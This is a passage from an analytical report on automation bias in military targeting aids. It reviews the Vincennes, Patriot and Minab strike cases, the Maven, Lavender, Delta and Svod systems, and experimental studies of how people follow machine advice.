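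The crew's belief also became the first official version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially told the public the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor. Correcting this account required the ship's own tapes.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the software's output was wrong and the crews believed it. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

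On the night of March 22, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query and got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its two airmen did not know about. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, in line with their rules of engagement, and both airmen died.

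The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes, listed many contributory factors. Three concern the aid and its users:

- **The classification criteria were too broad.** Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. A jet on a normal descent could meet them.
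- **The crew had little else to go on.** The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay. It also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
- **The Army had trained crews to "trust the Patriot system"**, react quickly and engage early. Their training covered generic threats, not how to spot a false alarm.

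The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no good reason to treat the computer's label as provisional.

In another incident, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and hit it, killing the pilot. Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). These two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

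A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gave more attention to the conditions in which Patriot operated. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the software was right 99.99 percent of the time would trust each warning far too much.

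Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The task force described the operating protocol in Iraq as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended more operator control. But more control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, relying on a label they had no way to question.

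The Army already had evidence that the label could be wrong. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crew training never included the warning. The Army's board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators, who did what their training and their branch's culture had taught them.

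An earlier failure helps explain that culture. In 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from tracking a Scud missile, which then killed 28 Americans in a barracks (The Register, 2004). A crew that hesitates can also get people killed, so an aid that only encouraged hesitation would not be an improvement.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The case closely resembles the first section's example of a building on an old list, except that here the answer was available years in advance.

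The public account relies heavily on anonymous officials, and much of the detail comes from Bloomberg investigations that other outlets have summarized. The fullest summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the text, which lists reliance on AI as one of several contributing failures. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, also cites old data, old satellite images and the AI system.

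#### The entry and the correction

The school stood on land once belonging to the military compound. According to Erfan, walls and separate entrances apparently cut it off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019.

The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes newspaper reporting from June, says staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office had criticized the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to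 it.

One of the government's systems recorded that the building was a school, but the people who planned the strike worked from a different database, which still listed it as part of the Guard compound. Central Command fired on coordinates from that database.

Commanders may have known that the database was generally unreliable. According to Σγούρδου (2026), CNN reported in July that the US military ignored warnings about old data in it. But a general warning is hard to act on if nothing marks which entries are old.

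#### The checks before the strike

US forces received the order for a large assault only in the last days of February, and they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Erfan reports that staff used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to build and vet target lists in minutes, which used to take hours.

The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department, under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A full team might still have missed the error, but finding schools on target lists is a large part of its job.

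Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how a last review normally works. In the final day or two, people look over the targets, and if they notice an anomaly, they ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the site. This sequence is weak because the software best at spotting small changes runs only after a person becomes suspicious, and a reviewer with an old picture and an entry that matches it has little reason for suspicion.

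#### What the staff expected of Maven

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. This is the most important finding for the design of decision aids.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence, looks for anything that would disqualify a target, and flags inconsistencies that people missed.

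Palantir's denial and the staff's expectation are compatible. Maven may never have been meant to check the age of an entry, while officers under pressure assumed that it did. They would then have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. This kind of error of omission can occur without any false statement from the aid if users misunderstand what it checks. An aid could easily prevent it by listing beside each target which checks it had and had not run.

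The evidence for this expectation is thin. It comes from unnamed officials, and it is unclear how many people shared the expectation or whether any of them approved this target. The new feature shows that Palantir could build such a check, but it doesn't show that the check would have saved the school. Software can compare only the records it can access, and the 2019 note was in an unconnected system. Still, the age of the imagery alone would have justified a flag, and the school appeared in public sources. According to Albergotti, Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

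#### Whether to blame people or AI

The reporting in March mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error. Albergotti, whose sources blamed the analysts who build target lists, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) held the Pentagon responsible.

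By the fall, the emphasis had changed. Bloomberg reported in September and October that the Pentagon's unreleased review cites overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the March reports explain where the error came from and the later ones explain why nobody caught it. People let the entry go out of date and decided how fast to work and how many reviewers to keep. The software then passed the entry along quickly without flagging a possible problem. The claim that AI picked out the school has much weaker support, because none of these accounts establishes whether Maven suggested or ranked this target or only displayed an entry already on the list.

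Blaming "humans, not AI" can also obscure whether the software was good enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. That is a fair judgment of the command, but a tool that can read the date on an image and doesn't show it makes verification harder.

#### The number of dead

Death counts for the Minab school strike range from just over 150 to 182. Early American reports, such as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), gave lower bounds. Iranian state media's figures differ between reports. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives 168 civilians killed, while CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites state media for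 168 children and 14 adults.

| Reported deaths | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| More than 150, at least 123 of them children | Erfan, drawing on Bloomberg (September) |
| 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | The Minab prosecutor's final count, according to Crust News (October) |
| At least 165 civilians | Michigan Public (March) |
| 168 civilians | PressTV, an Iranian state outlet (July) |
| At least 175 | Crootof (April) |
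| 182: 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, according to CNN (July) |

The prosecutor's count is the most specific because it sorts the dead by role, down to a bus driver and a clinic technician. The prosecutor is an official of a state at war with the United States, but the count is lower than most of the other figures.

#### The unpublished report

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. An official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of a strike on the site almost immediately. By March 11 a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American missile, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation.

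CNN's sources say investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from the interviews. One source said commanders still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake. A US official instead told CNN that the investigation had replaced the usual review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed more study.

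In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has released it since. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It also found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

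### Different failures, different remedies

| Case | What the software held | What the people deciding believed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct data: a climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code | An F-14 was diving at the ship | Under four minutes |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A wrong label: anti-radiation missile | The same | About one minute |
| Minab | An outdated entry; the correction was in an unconnected system | The building belonged to a naval base | Reportedly minutes of staff work where it once took hours |

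More trust in the machine might have saved Flight 655, but too much trust led to the destruction of the Tornado. At Minab, trust made little difference, because an officer who distrusted the software would still have seen an entry with no sign of trouble. Training people to rely on aids more, or less, therefore can't be the whole remedy.

On the Vincennes, a decision aid would have been useful if it had dissented. The ship's system recorded the aircraft as climbing while crew members on the internal circuits were reporting that it was descending. A modern aid that could follow the crew's reports could briefly point out the contradiction to the person about to fire. The warning would have to be hard to ignore, because an officer who stood up and suggested the aircraft was an airliner got only a raised hand in response.

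A Patriot crew needed to know how weak the evidence was for labeling a Tornado as a missile. The aircraft's flight path met very broad criteria, and its failure to answer an encrypted query counted as a sign of hostility. The Defense Science Board noted that the query system had performed poorly in many training exercises. An accurate display would have shown that the track resembled a missile, that the missing reply meant little, and that a few more seconds of flight might change the classification.

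For the school, the aid should have flagged that the imagery was seven years old and required a person to confirm the building's use before it stayed on the list. Deferring in this way is the easiest of the three to build, and it had the most time to work because the entry sat in the database for years before anyone fired. It also depends on connecting the databases, which is the least glamorous engineering of the three.

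### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries begin after a disaster, so they cannot count those an aid prevented. The two Patriot shootings amount to 18 percent of American engagements, or about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. Both figures are correct, but neither includes the times a crew overruled a wrong label or the software stopped a crew's mistake. For Minab, the missing figure is how many of the other first-day targets rested on entries just as old. If hundreds did and this was the only bad one, it was luck that there weren't more errors. If staff had caught and removed dozens of bad entries, the process worked better than this one strike suggests.

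Hindsight also makes the decisive fact look more obvious than it was. Fogarty's team could replay seven minutes of data second by second, already knowing the outcome. Rogers was working from a string of shouted reports. A year earlier, an Iraqi attack had badly damaged another American ship, USS Stark, in the same waters, and the inquiry listed the memory of that attack among the influences on his decision.

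Witness testimony does not reliably solve this problem. Crew members on the Vincennes firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes show the airliner at that altitude about half a minute after the missile hit, as the plane fell toward the sea.

Much of the evidence is not public. The Defense Science Board's full report and the Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootings are classified, and the public version of Fogarty's report has many deletions. The institutions under scrutiny also control most of what is released. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which received the Minab findings in April.

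The Vincennes recorded the data in its radar and computers, but investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not reconstruct what the captain and his air-defense adviser had called up on their consoles. This gap is serious for a decision aid, because investigators often need to establish whether a warning reached the person who needed it. They cannot tell from a log of the software's data unless it also records what appeared on the screen and when.

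## What is known from systems in use

Unlike accident inquiries, records of routine use could show how often an aid is right, how long people spend checking it, and how often they overrule it. Armed forces have published very little of this information. The fullest public record concerns the US military's Maven Smart System, and much of it comes from the people who built, bought or sold the software.

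### Maven, from detection to order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision. It has grown into the main American targeting platform, with more than 100,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

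CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most complete public description of Maven. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a detection, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the program. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the Army version, in which the request first goes up the chain of command for approval.

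A separate Palantir product connects language models to all this. Users can query documents in plain English, ask about battlefield conditions and get proposed courses of action. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, that a language model can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

It is unclear how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Anthropic's model Claude together to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude, which the Pentagon has since barred in a contract dispute, as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could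 be right if older software ranks the targets and the language model passes on the request. A staff needs to know which component ranked a target to find out why it was ranked where it was.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the developers counted six points where a person took part in the cycle leading to a strike. With Maven, computers took over three, and a person only supervised the fourth. That left two where a person did more than supervise, according to reporting from 2023 and 2024, and the commander still made the final decision to strike.

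Palantir says customers can automate more. According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), the platform can pass a target directly to a weapon once a person approves it. In one example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms by releasing the missile. The pilot is nominally a second human check, but has little to check the target against if they see only what the same software sent.

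### Claims about staffing, speed and accuracy

The best-known claim for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's brief draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. It deliberately leaves out operational details, so an outsider can't tell what "performance" covered or whether anyone counted wrong targets. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so a targeting mistake would not have killed civilians.

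Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, has made a smaller claim. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, relaying a report in The Economist, quotes him as saying that a staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. That is a tenfold saving rather than a hundredfold one, though he may have had a broader task in mind.

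An Army general cited in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* said that passing a target from the Army to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes in the first exercise, in 2020. It now takes less than one minute. The target was an inflatable tank in the open. The figure measures how fast data moves between units and excludes the time someone needs to decide whether an apparent tank is real.

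CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but it infers this from how the software works, not from a count of errors. The public accuracy figures are old. In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among the program's achievements, but it gives no test results. The claim may well be true, since computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024.

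Users have sometimes compensated for an algorithm's weaknesses themselves. Probasco found that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, and that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine, but whether they notice an error probably depends on what kind it is. A soldier can see that the algorithm has drawn a yellow box around a bush, but not that a database entry is out of date.

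### The time left for review

CSIS says the more than 1,000 targets on the first day against Iran were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare, citing White House figures, says the campaign took 38 days to pass 13,000 targets, an average of about 340 a day. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. According to Probasco, the Army aims to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed.

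Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target, but a rough estimate is possible from the number of targets. The estimates in the table are based on work around the clock. The middle column is for one officer who approves every target in turn, and the last is for a cell of 20, as in Scarlet Dragon, with ten people on duty at a time who only review targets.

| Volume | Time per target, one approving officer | Working time per target, whole cell |
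|---|---|---|
| 340 a day (38-day average against Iran) | About 4 minutes | About 42 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (first day against Iran) | 86 seconds | About 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (claimed capacity with language models) | 17 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (Army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

The cell's time on each target had to cover finding it, matching a weapon to it, estimating civilian harm and checking the result. If a quarter of the work went into checking, each first-day target got three or four minutes of checking. A cell of 2,000 on the same shifts would have had 24 working hours per target for all four tasks.

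These estimates could be far too low. Central Command's staff is surely larger than 20, and several officers can hold approval authority. Analysts had also prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, so their review could have been spread over months or years, though the extra years did not help at Minab. The estimates are most informative for targets that staffs found during the war, which had no earlier review.

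Defense One concludes from Minab that targeting now moves faster than people can validate it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, similarly says that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Both judgments are consistent with the arithmetic, but neither includes a measured review time.

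### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) contains the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after an AI aid arrived. The monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026. It covers Somalia, where US special forces received Maven's detection algorithms in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

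| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from a higher number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could still have contributed to the increase, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster.

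Other changes could explain both parts. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule that commanders be nearly certain no civilians would be harmed (The Intercept, 2020). Most of the "before" period therefore fell under the stricter rule, and all of the "after" period under the looser one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports US Africa Command's own explanation, which was that Somali forces were operating faster and finding more targets.

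The counts are also uncertain because several countries' forces can carry out air strikes in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion risk blaming the United States for other countries' attacks, while narrow ones could miss covert American strikes.

Maven may also have been little used for part of the "after" period, and it can't have caused or prevented many deaths while analysts were ignoring it. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms in Somalia worked badly and that analysts quickly stopped using them, until the project sent somebody to persuade them to try again. The software remained unreliable for years.

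Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm holds up, but the data can't show that Maven caused the rise. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the figures, and the article contains no Pentagon response.

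One case is more informative about how an aid can mislead. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that the people inside were farm laborers on their way home. Two died and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If the survivor's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle but could not identify who was in it. A commander in the middle of a raid may easily have read "vehicle detected" as "threat detected".

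### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel used two targeting aids in Gaza from October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender concerns people. Before the war, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts used to produce about 50 a year.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, a pace at which one person could review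 all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

An error rate of 10 percent would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but only if the sample represented the whole list. The army reportedly moved the cutoff score for Lavender's list as its demand for targets changed. A lower cutoff admits weaker cases, so an error rate measured at one cutoff doesn't hold at another. A marking also counted as correct if the person had some link to an armed group, a much looser test than whether the law permits an attack.

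The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal conditions. The Guardian then pointed to a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of armed groups, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

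In December 2024, the Washington Post published an account that falls between the two. Its sources said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one early in the war. They also said some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the predictions. The Post also reported that an internal audit had found errors in software for processing Arabic. The military answered that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders, and that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

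The accounts of review time may describe different things. The military's statement concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks, mostly with junior suspects. If both are accurate, written rules required independent review while officers were making 20-second checks. Neither side has released records showing how common such checks were. The officers are anonymous and some were troubled by what they had done, while the military has an obvious interest in the outcome.

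### Delta and Svod

Delta is a shared digital map on which Ukrainian drone crews, scouts and staffs enter and see enemy positions. Volunteers started it, and the defense ministry later adopted it across the armed forces. Software helps detect vehicles in the drone video. Because units at many levels see the same map, a crew near the front can correct a report that a distant staff would have to take on trust, but a mistaken report can also spread quickly.

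Russia's Svod, which the defense ministry announced as a system for tactical commanders, is supposed to combine satellite, aerial and radio intelligence. Russian officials say AI will also model the situation and suggest decisions. Such suggestions would bear much more directly on a commander's choice than a shared map does. There is no good public evidence of how well Svod works or how often commanders follow its suggestions.

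### How the systems show doubt

Published descriptions of Maven cover its map, boxes and menus in detail, but don't establish whether users see a confidence score beside a detection, the date of the underlying intelligence, or a warning when two sources conflict. It is also not public how the check Palantir added after Minab displays the inconsistencies it finds.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told a conference that a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) surrounds every AI-generated product, Breaking Defense reported. The label shows officers where a product came from, but it is the same on a near-certain detection and on a guess, so it can't help them choose which to recheck.

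Maven's early version unintentionally showed when its detections were uncertain. The algorithm processed each frame of video separately, so the box around an uncertain object flickered on and off. Manson reports that analysts found this distracting, which is one reason they stopped using that version. A steadier box is easier to work with, but it removes a cue that the detection is uncertain unless the designers provide another.

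Lavender's reported scores are the clearest example of a confidence display in these systems, but a score used to decide who goes on a list is of little use if the reviewer only checks the person's sex. The age of Lavender's data also appears to have been a serious problem. Abraham's sources said the army sometimes bombed a home hours after an alert that the target had arrived, without checking again, when the target had already left. Public accounts of the Gospel, Delta and Svod don't explain how the software indicates confidence, old data or conflicting sources.

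### Comparisons nobody has made

No public study compares similar strikes with and without a decision aid in the same war. The closest case is Somalia, where the rules of engagement changed at almost the same time as the software. Staffing and speed figures come from exercises without a published control group, and officers and companies with a stake in the program reported most of them.

Secrecy makes even basic facts slow to emerge. For example, Maven's part in the Baghdadi raid became public seven years later. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who now studies AI, admits not knowing exactly how the military is using AI against Iran.

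The Pentagon may already hold much of the data needed for a proper comparison. People familiar with Maven told Manson that the system tags every piece of data so an investigator could trace it. If the tags also record what users opened and when, an inspector could measure review times, count how often officers rejected a recommendation, and compare error rates for new and old entries. But someone would also have to establish what each strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, considers this the larger gap. He says that "if you don't assess the effects", you can't tell whether the tools help. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

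## Experiments on how people follow machine advice

Field records rarely show whether an officer who approved a machine's recommendation was right to do so. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer, choose when the aid will be wrong, and count how often people follow it anyway. But experiments are less realistic, since most participants so far have been students, cadets or members of the public doing simple tasks on a screen with no lives at stake.

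### Two error rates

People can misuse advice in two ways, and each needs its own measure:

- **Following wrong advice:** of the cases in which the aid was wrong, the share in which the person adopted its answer. This captures errors of commission.
- **Rejecting right advice:** of the cases in which the aid was right, the share in which the person stuck to a different answer. This captures algorithm aversion.

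Researchers can measure both rates most clearly by counting only the cases in which the aid contradicts the person's first answer, because when the two agree, the person has nothing to accept or reject.

Lowering one rate can raise the other. Suppose staff officers judge whether buildings on a list are still in military use, and an aid contradicts them on 100 buildings. The aid is right about 70 of these and the officers are right about the other 30.

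| How the officers respond | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Right advice rejected (of 70) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid four times in five, whether it is right or wrong | 24 (80%) | 14 (20%) | 62 |
| Follow the aid two times in five, whether it is right or wrong | 12 (40%) | 42 (60%) | 46 |
| Follow it four times in five when it is right, two in five when it is wrong | 12 (40%) | 14 (20%) | 74 |

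A general warning to distrust the aid could move officers from the first row to the second. They would follow wrong advice half as often, but reject right advice three times as often and end up with fewer correct answers. To reach the third row, they need a way to tell right advice from wrong.

The totals weight all mistakes equally, but a commander would consider some worse than others. If the aid's errors mostly put clinics on the target list, a staff might reasonably reject a lot of correct advice to avoid those errors.

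### Early experiments

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of this kind. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

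Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

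The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with about 84 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, its users got 83 right, compared with 72 for the others. On the 12 where it failed, its users got fewer than six right, while the others got almost all of them right. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good, assuming that people kept relying on it as much and that all events mattered equally.

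These students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that it was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent. Aviation Today describes a similar gap between belief and behavior among pilots in a flight simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking people how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do.

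The error counts don't show whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid instead. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. A display that puts the contrary evidence in plain view might prevent the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied how people follow machine advice in a simulated battlefield task, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. Participants studied a map of enemy and friendly units, picked the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Rovira and colleagues compared four aids. One listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units and left the choice open. The other three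 recommended pairings, showing either a ranked list of every pairing, the top three, or only the best. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

When the aids were right, recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did and also sped up decisions. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain information. Even a ranked list of every option misled people, so an aid that ranks three courses of action for a commander does not avoid the problem.

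The damage was greater with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, probably because its users rarely saw it fail. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera similarly reported that people made more errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving an aid can therefore make its users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that designers can heavily automate gathering and analyzing information, but should leave people more of the work in high-risk decisions. This gives experimental support to the distinction between a fusion aid and a targeting aid. The distinction is less clear in practice, since labeling a building "command post" in a fused picture already involves a judgment.

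### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After each answer, most got a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also scored respondents on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

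People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle of the scale and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The rise was steeper for familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI. There, the rate rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22.

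If the pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, and only deeper knowledge would reverse this. There are three reasons for caution:

- **Switching is not error.** Because the advice was random, some people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake.
- **Few people were at the top of the scale.** Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of some 9,000 got both knowledge questions fully right.
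- **Many respondents could barely do the task.** In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, little better than a coin toss. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

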